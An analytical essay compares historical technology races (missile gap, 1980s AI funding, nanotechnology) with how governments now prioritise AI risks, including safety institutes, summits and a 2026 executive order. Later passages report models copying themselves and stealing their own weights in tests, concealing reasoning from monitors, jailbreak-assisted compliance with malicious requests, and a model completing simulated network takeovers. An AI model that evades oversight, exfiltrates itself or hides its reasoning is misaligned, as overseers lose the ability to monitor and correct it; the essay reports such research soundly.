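Historians can now use records from past races to check how much of what was claimed about rivals was true, which outsiders cannot yet do for claims about what the Chinese government privately wants from AI. Between 1957 and 1961 many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. In the early 1980s American and British officials feared that Japan would take the lead in computing. From 2000 governments competed over nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. In each case people who controlled budgets acted on the claim of a race.

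### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. In October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. American intelligence agencies then had to estimate how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would have. Their estimates changed greatly over four years, according to a 1968 history by the CIA official Howard Stoertz, reproduced in the CIA's *Documentation for the Alleged "Missile Gap"* (1970).

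| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force | Expected by |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Possibly 500 missiles | Mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | Probably 140–200 launchers | Mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers | Already in place |

Even the last figure was too high. Day's *Of myths and missiles* puts the number at only four. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* counts two at the end of 1960 and adds that the United States never had fewer ICBMs in place than the Soviet Union during those years.

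American analysts knew a good deal about Soviet missile tests, which they could monitor, but very little about factories and launch sites. Because they could not watch most of the country, they reasoned that launch sites might exist even though they had found none. They also assumed that Soviet leaders would want a large force quickly. But the leaders had probably decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs, which were very bulky, and wait for a smaller model. British analysts estimated ICBMs more accurately from much the same raw intelligence, which suggests that American assumptions caused a good part of the error.

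Sherman Kent, who ran the office that drafted the estimates, knew how weak the evidence was. In an unpublished note of February 1961 he wrote that his staff would have preferred to give no figures for Soviet missile production. The threat was so serious, he explained, that "we do not have the option whether or not to talk in numbers".

Until January 1960, the Pentagon told Congress how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, not how many it probably would. Critics of President Eisenhower compared this maximum with the number the United States planned to build. A Soviet analyst who compared the American maximum with Soviet plans could also have found an alarming gap, but in the other direction.

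Several groups gained from the comparison. The Air Force, which would operate the American missiles, consistently gave the highest intelligence estimates. Senator John F. Kennedy used the gap in his 1960 presidential campaign, complaining of "penny-pinching budget cutbacks", according to the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". When his son asked why he exaggerated, he replied that the important thing was "that Americans believed in our power".

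Eisenhower had photographs from U-2 spy planes that cast doubt on the missile gap, but he could not publish them without revealing what the planes could do. According to Day, Kennedy had heard the administration's view before he took office but preferred the Air Force's figures, contrary to the popular story that he was uninformed until then.

The claim of a missile gap helped win a good deal of money. After Sputnik, the government started or accelerated about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once, according to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. In early 1961, while the gap was still in dispute, Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* reported plans for 500 Minuteman missiles, produced at 30 a month. By September the estimate of the Soviet force had collapsed, but Kennedy kept backing the programme, and the Minuteman force eventually reached 1,000.

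Missile orders did not shrink when the gap disappeared, which suggests that officials had other reasons for wanting the missiles. By then there were factories and bases to keep busy, and the president had promised strength. Some officials also had a better reason, since missiles in underground silos would be harder to destroy than the exposed bombers and missiles already in the force. The correction did have some effect. Bird and Bird say that it gave the government a new basis for deciding what to buy in 1962 and 1963. Wohlstetter (1974), a strategist who rejected the idea of a spiralling arms race, pointed out that American spending on strategic forces fell steeply from its high level of 1956–61.

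The head of Air Force intelligence did not accept the new estimate. In the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), he still put the Soviet force at about 50 launchers, partly on the grounds that the Soviet Union's "current aggressive foreign policy" indicated that it must have a substantial number. Because he inferred the weapons from the rival's attitude, his belief was very hard to refute by looking for them.

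Work on some risks continued during the race. Officials paid a great deal of attention to the danger of surprise attack, which fit the idea of a race, and new missiles in silos and submarines reduced that danger. Diplomats also kept working on a nuclear test ban, and both sides stopped testing from late 1958 until September 1961, the period when talk of a race was most intense. So a government can negotiate restraint while it believes it is behind.

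Being wrong did Kennedy almost no harm. The exposure hurt Khrushchev more, because it destroyed his bluff during a crisis over Berlin. Many historians think he sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for the shortage of ICBMs at home. If they are right, his exaggeration helped provoke an American build-up that left the Soviet Union really behind, and his attempt to catch up brought the two countries close to nuclear war.

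### Japan and the thinking computer

In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a ten-year project to build a "Fifth Generation" of computers that would reason from stored knowledge, understand speech and translate between languages. The ministry eventually spent about $400 million on the project. In 1983 the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, which argued that the Japanese were about to take the lead in AI, an American invention, while the United States ignored the danger.

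According to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), other computer scientists responded to the book by calling Feigenbaum "chicken little", but Congress took him seriously. He told a House committee that reasoning machines were "the manifest destiny of computing" and suggested that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder, might lead the response. DARPA had funded his research for years. He had also co-founded two AI companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, which won contracts from the programme that followed.

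Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted more money for computer research because he thought chips, computer design and AI were ready for rapid progress. In 1982 he justified the amount he requested by pointing to Japan. He wrote that American firms had already lost ground in memory chips and that AI was "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field".

Kahn and DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, also went to Japan and came back convinced that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong path. Cooper still used the Japanese threat, "unabashedly" by his own account, in private talks with members of Congress. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he said later. An aide to the House Armed Services Committee, worried that DARPA was too relaxed about Japan, urged Cooper to spend substantially more than the $50 million he had requested for the first year. Congress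 approved the Strategic Computing Initiative, and President Reagan signed it into law in December 1983.

This is unusually clear evidence for two of the explanations of race talk at once. Cooper used the race as cover for a programme he wanted anyway, and the cover was useful because the members of Congress who voted for the programme seem to have believed in the race. Officials who had checked the claim were using it to persuade politicians who had not, so asking whether "Washington" believed in the race would miss the difference between them.

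Japan was only one of the arguments for the plan. Its backers talked to researchers mainly about new money for their laboratories and to generals about weapons. Cooper insisted that the plan promise specific products by specific dates: a vehicle that would drive itself across a battlefield, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help admirals manage a fleet. Kahn objected that researchers cannot schedule discoveries, and compared the demand to asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe beforehand what they would find. But Cooper thought that Congress would not pay for a vague promise, so the promises became deadlines that engineers had to meet, an unusually clear example of the promise-requirement cycle.

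The programme's critics raised questions that people now ask about AI. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group formed out of worry about nuclear war, warned that DARPA was paying for machines that would decide on their own whom to kill. Some members also argued that computers were too unreliable to control nuclear weapons. The group's opposition improved the programme's standing in the Pentagon. Frederick Brooks, a software expert, and Robert Everett, who had helped build America's computerised air defences, raised objections of a more technical kind in a Defense Science Board report published a year after the programme began. In it, Brooks warned against wasting "a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not ready. The programme's plan had layers for chips, computer design, AI software and military uses, but none for finding out whether autonomous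 weapons would be safe.

This mattered less than the critics had feared, because DARPA could not build the weapons. Roland and Shiman judge that the programme "never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised". DARPA cancelled the self-driving vehicle and the pilot's assistant. Computer vision and expert systems (programs meant to reproduce a specialist's reasoning) were the greatest disappointments. Speech recognition, however, met its goals, and a system for the Pacific Fleet did planning work in 90 minutes that usually took staff about 15 hours. A program that organised military transport reportedly contributed enough to the 1991 Gulf War to justify all of DARPA's AI spending in those years. Computers that run many processors at once progressed well enough that DARPA gradually made them the programme's main purpose.

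Japan did not take over computing either. The Fifth Generation project strengthened its research base, but America's lead in AI and software grew during the decade. Roland and Shiman credit only part of that growth to Strategic Computing, and the rest to chip makers, Microsoft and the entertainment industry's work on computer graphics. They also report that some of the programme's supporters thought Japan was on the wrong track before the United States responded.

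The first cuts to AI research funding, in 1986, came from Congress's effort to reduce the federal deficit and had little to do with how well AI was working. Because Reagan protected his planned missile shield, other defence research had to absorb more of the reductions. Between January and July, the 1986 budget of DARPA's main computing office fell from $244.5 million to $169.4 million.

Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician who took over the office in 1987, decided that AI was not ready. He thought that computers were too slow and that the field needed new ideas, which a crash programme could not produce. He compared the pursuit of AI to rowing to the moon. Funding for AI and robotics in his office fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. Strategic Computing as a whole received its largest annual budget, $132 million, in 1988, as Schwartz moved money towards faster computers.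 The market for specialised AI computers also collapsed in 1987, and people in the field came to call this period an "AI winter".

Congress had funded the programme largely to beat Japan at AI, but it continued after DARPA had lost much of its enthusiasm for AI. DARPA let it expire in June 1993, after spending $1 billion, and Congress never asked for an account of what the money had bought. DARPA had commissioned Roland and Shiman's history of the programme, but a new manager withdrew the funding, which nearly ended the book. He reasoned that a favourable history would look like a whitewash and that the agency's enemies would use an unfavourable one. The historians relied heavily on papers that former employees had kept in garages and attics, so their account is fairly independent of DARPA's own.

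Britain started a similar programme after an earlier disappointment with AI. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to a research council that AI had delivered little of what its promoters promised, and support for the field in British universities shrank. The Japanese announcement helped researchers win it back. The Alvey Programme began in 1983 and cost about £350 million over five years. The government paid about £200 million and industry paid the rest. Firms and universities worked together on chips, software engineering, human-computer interaction, and "intelligent knowledge-based systems", a name for AI that avoided the discredited term.

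Alvey's teams did respectable research and built lasting links between universities and companies. But the government had wanted a competitive British computer industry, and research alone could not provide the factories, investment and customers it needed. In 1990 the Japanese company Fujitsu bought most of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker.

### Nanotechnology and the disputed safety budget

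President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, which went on to coordinate the work of 25 federal agencies. Officials at the National Science Foundation soon forecast a world market of $1 trillion by 2015 for products that used nanotechnology. In 2004 Lux Research, a consultancy, forecast $2.6 trillion by 2014. Lux counted the full price of goods that contained a little nanotechnology, so a car with a nanoscale coating could add its whole price to the total. Such a forecast measures how widely manufacturers will use a technology more than how much value it will add.

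Supporters also talked about rivals. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2013), they argued that competitiveness, technological leadership and national security required "an aggressive approach". Some critics thought that so much public money might distort decisions that belonged to the market, while others complained that the government did too little to turn research into products.

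It is still hard to say who won the nanotechnology race or whether the forecasts came true. The Congressional Research Service's *Nanotechnology* explains that revenue and market share figures are not widely available, so analysts count research spending, papers and patents instead. By those measures the United States appeared to lead overall, although China and the European Union had overtaken it in the number of papers. Nanotechnology had no clear year of failure and no sudden loss of funding. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Budget* put total federal spending since 2001 at almost $18 billion, including the 2012 request.

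Unlike the other two cases, nanotechnology had an official safety budget. Some materials behave differently as tiny particles, and toxicologists worried about what these particles might do in lungs or rivers. Congress therefore wanted to know how much nanotechnology funding went to environmental, health and safety research. Four different figures were available for 2006.

| Who counted | What they included | Amount | Share of $1.3 billion |
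|---|---|---|---|
| The Initiative's 2008 safety strategy | A broad list of projects related to risk | $68 million | 5.2% |
| Federal agencies | Projects they reported as mainly about risk | $37.7 million | 2.9% |
| Congress's auditors | The agencies' list, without 22 unsuitable projects | About $31 million | 2.4% |
| Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies | Only projects highly relevant to risk | About $13 million | 1.0% |

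The Government Accountability Office's *Nanotechnology* (2008) gives the agencies' figure of $37.7 million for research on the risks of nanotechnology, and Technology Law Source's *NNI Estimate of Federal EHS Research Funding Off by 18%* (2008) summarises what the office's auditors found wrong with it. Of the 119 projects on the list, 22 had little to do with those risks and were mostly about detecting or cleaning up other environmental hazards. For example, developing a nanoscale sensor that finds lead in drinking water is both nanotechnology and environmental research, but it doesn't show whether nanoparticles harm the people who make the sensor.

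The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, based at the Woodrow Wilson Center in Washington, used a stricter test, asking whether a study would directly help someone understand what makes a nanomaterial dangerous. In *Federal nanotech risk research plan still comes up short* (2008), the project's director, David Rejeski, called the official $68 million "an inflated estimate" and said that only 40% of the projects listed were highly relevant to risk, while the rest had "only tangential relevance".

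The four counts differ mainly in what they count as safety research, and none of them is simply false. A study of how nanoparticles move through the body may be useful both for delivering drugs and for judging toxicity, so a reasonable person could include or exclude it. But agencies had a reason to include doubtful cases, since a larger safety figure helped them answer critics without spending more. The Project's staff had the opposite incentive because they were campaigning for more safety research. The auditors had no obvious stake in the total. Their correction reduced it by less than a fifth, but they checked only whether projects were mainly about nanotechnology's risks, not how useful the projects were.

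The Project's staff also presented safety funding as a race. *Europe spends nearly twice as much as US on nanotech risk research* (2008) compared about $24 million in European spending with the Project's own figure of $13 million for the United States. The comparison worked by embarrassment, since nobody seems to have feared that safety research would put Europe ahead, and it shows that people who want caution can also use a rival's example. Andrew Maynard, the Project's chief science adviser, also argued in terms that supporters of growth would accept. In *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008* (2008), he praised the technology's vast potential and warned that its success was not "a foregone conclusion".

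The campaign may have had some effect. Reported safety spending rose from about $38 million in 2006 to $90 million in 2010, according to GAO, and also grew as a share of the total. Officials defended their record throughout. When a National Research Council panel criticised their safety strategy, they complained in the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Response to NRC Report* (2009) that the panel had put "inordinate emphasis" on one document and judged it as a detailed plan, which they said it was never meant to be. Bart Gordon, who chaired the House science committee, proposed that at least 10% of federal nanotechnology research money, about $150 million a year, should go to safety, but Congress never made this law.

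### A fixed share for ethics

The Human Genome Project, which sequenced the human genome between 1990 and 2003, had something like the rule that Gordon wanted. James Watson, the first head of the American effort, announced in 1988 that part of its budget would go to studying the project's ethical, legal and social implications. The National Institutes of Health eventually spent 5% of its genome budget on this work, and Congress made that share a legal minimum in 1993. The Department of Energy, the other American funder, spent about 3%.

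A fixed share is useful in a race because money for studying the consequences grows whenever enthusiasm brings in more money for the science. The arrangement was tested in 1998, when the company Celera announced that it would finish the genome before the public project did. Government scientists hurried to keep up and published rough drafts earlier than planned, but they did not take the ethics money to pay for the faster work. Researchers with these ethics grants studied, among other things, how insurers and employers might use genetic tests, and their work informed the debate that led to a 2008 federal law against genetic discrimination.

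That took eighteen years from the start of the project, and critics complained that the grants produced many academic papers with no clear route into policy. The programme studied what society should do with genetic knowledge, not whether sequencing machines were dangerous, so it could do its work without asking the scientists to slow down. That probably helps explain why they tolerated it.

The nanotechnology figures also show how reserving a fixed share of funding can fail. Five per cent of $1.3 billion is $65 million. The agencies would already have met a 5% rule in 2006 by the broad official count of $68 million, without funding another study, but by the Project's count they would have had to spend five times what they did. The genome programme mostly avoided this problem because it had its own office and grants, so researchers applied specifically for ethics money. For nanotechnology,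 officials went through existing projects afterwards and decided which ones to call safety research. The National Nanotechnology Initiative later warned readers that two of its reports on safety spending covered different sets of research.

### How far the comparison holds

These histories differ from the single curve on Gartner's chart. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (van Lente, Spitters and Peine, 2013) also found that patterns of hype "vary a lot" across internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors. It concluded that a field's ability to survive disappointment depends on how expectations at different levels affect one another.

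In the 1980s American officials had promoted the whole field of AI by promising machine intelligence, but when that goal looked remote, the cuts were uneven. Schwartz gave more money to speech research, which was making progress, and cut expert systems, which he thought had reached a dead end. The promise of nanotechnology was so loose that a failed product in one industry was little evidence against the rest. The missile programmes no longer depended much on the missile gap once the production lines were running.

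AI may not repeat any of these histories, partly because its funding has changed. Governments were the main patrons of AI research in the 1980s, so one sceptical official could cut a large part of the field's income. Private investors now provide most of the money. They could still lose confidence, but a change of mind at DARPA would have little effect on total funding.

The larger difference is in the technology. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, argues that the time was "not yet ripe" for many of Strategic Computing's goals, which is close to Schwartz's view at the time. Computers now have the power he said was missing, and AI's capabilities have arrived faster than most forecasters expected. Officials in the 1980s could ignore questions about autonomous weapons without consequences because the weapons never worked, but officials today cannot count on such weapons failing.

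The missile gap may be a better guide to AI than the earlier wave of AI funding. ICBMs worked as promised, but the Americans overestimated how many the Soviet Union had and how urgently its leaders wanted more. A person can accept that AI is advancing very quickly and still ask for evidence that the Chinese government is trying to reach AGI first. Belief in the missile gap ended when the United States found better ways of counting missiles. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show what its owners are training or what their government hopes to do with it.

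People can also underestimate a rival. Wohlstetter wrote that, for much longer than the three years or so of the missile gap, American analysts underestimated how many missiles and bombers the Soviet Union would deploy. He complained that the gap's fame had created a myth that Americans always overestimated the Soviets, which helped to hide the mistake.

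## Which AI risks official bodies take up

Governments cannot study every AI risk at once, and officials who believe their country is in a technological race will probably put first the risks that look like threats from a rival, such as cyberattacks, weapons, stolen American models and censored Chinese ones. They will probably give lower priority to risks that come from moving fast, such as accidents and loss of control, and to risks that involve no foreign rival, such as discrimination and job loss.

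This prediction, the sorting hypothesis, is fairly easy to check because several official bodies changed their names or remits as race talk grew. It is harder to show that race talk caused those changes, partly because AI models have also become much better at hacking. The most informative cases are therefore those where officials dropped a risk that had not shrunk. It also matters whether their staff stopped working on that risk or only stopped mentioning it.

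### From safety to security

Britain founded the first AI safety institute in November 2023, with a broad remit. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes plans to explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "humanity losing control of AI completely". The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* lists the institute's four areas of work: misuse, societal impacts, the safety and security of systems, and loss of control.

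The ministerial foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". In 1957, Sputnik made Americans fear what the Soviet Union might do with its rockets, but the foreword described the danger from AI as one shared by every country, because it came from "a technology of our own creation" rather than a rival.

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the new Labour government, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at a security conference in Munich. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as risks. Officials also announced a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and wrote that the institute would "not focus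 on bias or freedom of speech". They did not mention loss of control.

That is close to what the sorting hypothesis predicts, but the announcement exaggerated the change. Kyle said in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that Britain must not ignore this possibility. He also said that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias.

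The institute's later publications support the letter more than the announcement. In April 2025 it released RepliBench, a set of 65 tasks that test whether a model could copy itself to new computers, which would include obtaining money and computing power and stealing its own weights. Few governments would fear this from a rival's hackers. In December 2026, the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out the reasoning that overseers use to spot bad intentions. It also found that models have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to, and that other methods cannot yet fully replace reading it.

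In Britain, the hypothesis holds for bias, which is no longer part of the institute's work, but not for loss of control, which disappeared from one press release and stayed in the research. Kyle seems to have kept loss of control partly by redefining it. His letter described the danger from the models themselves as one of tomorrow's "security risks", a term that covers both spies and runaway programs.

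It is also doubtful that British officials were thinking of a race. They named no rival country in the announcement and wrote mostly about security and crime, saying that the change would raise public confidence in AI and so help the economy grow. The announcement came three days after the government had declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, where the American vice president, JD Vance, said that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* took the two decisions as a hint that Britain would follow the United States in avoiding regulation. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) treated the renaming as a turn towards defence and national security. Both could be right, and British ministers could have seen that "safety" had become an awkward word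 to use in Washington without believing in a race themselves.

The American change was sharper. The Biden administration had set up a US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that earlier officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". He told the centre to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also told it to look for hidden backdoors in adversaries' AI systems, resist foreign regulation of American companies, and assess the state of international competition in AI, so the same body now tests AI models for danger and tracks the race.

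The centre soon tested models from DeepSeek, a Chinese rival. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model had complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. It also counted how often DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. Weak safeguards are a problem in any country's models and worth testing for, but under the new remit they became a reason to distrust Chinese models.

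The Trump administration's Action Plan of July 2025 fits the hypothesis less well, although its first line described a race. As the hypothesis would predict, it directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. But it also proposed a research programme, involving CAISI, on understanding how AI models work and keeping them under control, on the grounds that the armed forces could not rely on systems whose behaviour they could not predict. Officials also planned a research hub to study AI's effect on jobs. A document about a race can evidently include a risk that doesn't involve a rival if officials present addressing it as necessary to win, or if enough voters care about it.

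### Four summits

Since 2023 governments have also signed declarations at international AI summits, the first of which was held at Bletchley Park in England. According to a minister's statement the following week, in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 9th November 2023* (2023), the participating countries committed to developing state-led testing and safety research, and companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models.

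| Summit | United States | Britain | China | What the declaration stressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or not, alongside bias and privacy |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | Safety, innovation and inclusivity; a separate ministers' statement covers weapons and AI that evades human oversight |
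| Paris, February 2025 | Refused | Refused | Signed | Access to AI, work, sustainability and fair competition |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Sharing AI's benefits, with security and trust as one theme of seven |

Loss of control became less prominent in the declarations between 2024 and 2026, while talk of a race was growing. However, it was replaced in Paris by risks such as unequal access and harm to workers. Under the hypothesis, officials should neglect these too, because no foreign rival is behind them either. The United States, where talk of a race was most prominent, refused to sign the Paris declaration.

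Countries cannot easily describe a danger as a rival's threat in a summit declaration they want that rival to sign. The hosts' aims probably shaped the declarations more than any race did. The French government wanted to attract investors, and India spoke for countries whose main complaint is that they have too little AI. National bodies are a better place to look for the effect of race claims on which risks get attention, because officials there write for their own country.

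### A model that could hack

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that turned out to be exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, and another was a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access to large technology companies, a bank, the Linux Foundation and over 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems first.

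A company's praise for its own product is weak evidence, but the British AI Security Institute also tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. The testers also had it try to take over a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that they estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

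The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the testers could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected target. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a newer version later completed all of the institute's attack simulations. In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster rate.

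Anthropic presented the danger partly in terms of a technological race, writing that it was another reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead". Officials and company executives already had the words to discuss this risk, and the White House could describe it as an adversary's weapon. This helps explain why the White House acted within weeks.

### The order that Trump postponed and then signed

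By May the White House had drafted an executive order. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the leaked draft. Most of it instructed federal agencies to improve their computer security. One section asked them to design a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before release, so that it could find and fix weaknesses. The draft also ruled out any compulsory licence.

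Trump was due to sign the AI executive order on 21 May with company leaders present. He called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, while some guests were in flight. According to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026), he said that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody", that he didn't want anything to get in the way, and that the order "could have been a blocker".

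Several other explanations were circulating. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) traces the decision to calls from David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, had reportedly said he would not oppose the scheme, but he now told Trump that voluntary review could turn into licensing. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, he also raised the fear that it would give China the lead. Musk and Zuckerberg both run companies that compete with Anthropic and OpenAI, which had favoured the order. A source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) gave a simpler reason, that Trump "just hates regulation". Others told Nextgov that some executives could not attend. The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies had also been arguing over who would do the testing.

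On 2 June, twelve days later, Trump signed a text that Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls nearly identical to the leaked draft. An important difference was the review, which fell from 90 days to 30. Shortening it made sense if fear of losing the race was the real obstacle. If the American lead was about three months, as Raschka later estimated, a 90-day wait could have used up all of it and a 30-day wait about a third.

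But the race argument was never very strong here. A company can train its next model while officials examine the current one, so a review delays sales much more than research, and any company could decline it. The government was also already restricting Anthropic, the leading American developer. Kahn reports that the White House had stopped it from giving more companies access to Mythos, on national security grounds, but had not applied the same scrutiny to OpenAI's almost equally capable GPT-5.5. Officials whose main concern was the American lead would have found that restriction harder to defend than a voluntary scheme. The evidence suggests that the race gave Trump a respectable reason for a decision that he, Sacks and two of Anthropic's competitors already preferred for other reasons, though it doesn't show that any of them was insincere about China.

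The signed order, the Executive Office of the President's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out three voluntary steps for companies. They may ask the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model". They may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. They may also work with officials to choose those partners, who would get early access to protect important systems. The 30-day limit covers only the time before partners get access, so the wait before a public release could be longer.

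The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which does the government's electronic spying, decides which models the order covers, using a secret test of "advanced cyber capabilities". No other danger can bring a model under the order, so one that helped people make biological weapons or deceived its operators would not qualify unless it could also hack. The text does not contain the word "safety" or mention CAISI, the government's testing centre. The Treasury and the departments of War and Homeland Security lead the work, and need only consult the Commerce Department, to which CAISI belongs. The House Republican Policy Committee's one-page summary, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), changes the order's "adversaries" to "foreign adversaries".

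The order fits the sorting hypothesis better than the other documents do, but it also has the strongest alternative explanation. A model had just found thousands of security flaws, and almost any government would have started with cybersecurity. The postponement is more revealing because people objected that the remedy might slow American companies down, even though it was voluntary and brief and addressed hacking, the risk that talk of a race should draw most attention to. Officials who believe in a race may readily take up threats from a rival and still resist any remedy that causes delay.

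Journalists and lawyers disagreed about how much the order changed. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes a fundamental shift from the earlier hands-off approach. Frazier and Rozenshtein had called the draft about as modest a measure as the government could write. The order was a large step given the administration's record, but a small one compared with what Mythos could do.

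Broader proposals did less well in the following months. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that officials also drafted an order to create a self-regulatory organisation for companies that build the most advanced models, but it stalled. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported in October that Trump had announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies and refused to cooperate with Beijing on safety. That refusal was not a settled policy, since within weeks he was talking about "joint guardrails" with Xi Jinping.

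### Catastrophe as a promise

The sorting hypothesis assumes that loss of control is a real danger and that race talk can draw attention away from it. Some STS scholars think that claims about AI catastrophe are promissory, much like race talk, because they attract attention, money and authority now by describing a future that nobody can inspect.

In a 2021 essay, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel gave this complaint a name, "criti-hype", which means criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. The critic accepts a company's claims about how powerful its product will be but calls the product terrible instead of wonderful. This does the company little harm, since saying that a product might end the world implies that it is impressive. Audétat similarly observes that fear can hold investors' attention as well as delight can.

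Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, describe five "decoys", topics that draw critics' attention away from the small group of companies and financiers who are gaining control of chips, data centres and labour. One decoy is AI safety. They argue that talk of existential risk lets AI companies present themselves as best placed to prevent a disaster, and lets a company market itself as more careful than its rivals. They put the race to build AGI under another decoy, the belief that AI is inevitable. So they see the race narrative and the catastrophe narrative as serving the same interests.

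Mythos gives some support to the theory of Vertesi and colleagues. Anthropic announced a dangerous model, presented itself as the responsible party, and will charge the chosen organisations for it once their free credits run out. But the theory fits too many outcomes to be tested as a whole. Vertesi and colleagues also count regulation and public consultation among the things that can strengthen the industry, and they say that decoys can arise without anyone intending them. It is hard to imagine anything a company could do, or a critic could study, that would count against the theory.

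Their narrower claim, that safety talk serves AI companies, is easier to check, and the evidence from May 2026 is mixed. Anthropic and OpenAI supported a review scheme they could easily comply with, but Musk and Zuckerberg lobbied against it. If the industry used safety talk simply as a distraction, its richest members should have wanted the president to sign.

The critics also disagree about who belongs to which camp. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) write that ties between the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen and Vice President Vance helped move existential risk to the centre of American policy. Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By*, use Andreessen's manifesto as their example of the opposite view, accelerationism, whose followers see caution about AI as the enemy. Oldenburg and Papyshev are surely right about Andreessen. Vance's speech in Paris and the June order,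 which covers only one risk, hacking, also make it very hard to believe that existential risk ever reached the centre of policy under Trump.

Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all the camps narrow the options. They compared Andreessen's manifesto with one text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity, and one from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which is concerned with present harms. They say each camp treats AI's course as more or less fixed, which leads people who fear extinction to ask for central control, accelerationists to reject rules, and some critics of present harms to think reform is futile. The comparison helps identify what each camp takes for granted, but it cannot show that these three texts changed any government's choices. MIRI is also an odd example of fatalism, since it wants governments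 to be able to stop AI development.

The research by Bareis and colleagues rests on more evidence. They searched two large databases of academic journals in September 2024 and selected 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. Many of the papers were poor. Some defined dangerous AI by its consciousness or self-awareness, which nobody knows how to measure, and others offered bold calculations of when machines would pass a point of no return. Few discussed who owns the technology or what it runs on. Bareis and colleagues borrow the phrase "wishful worries" for problems that would be nice to have compared with those people really face, and they recommend that regulators attend to how AI is used now.

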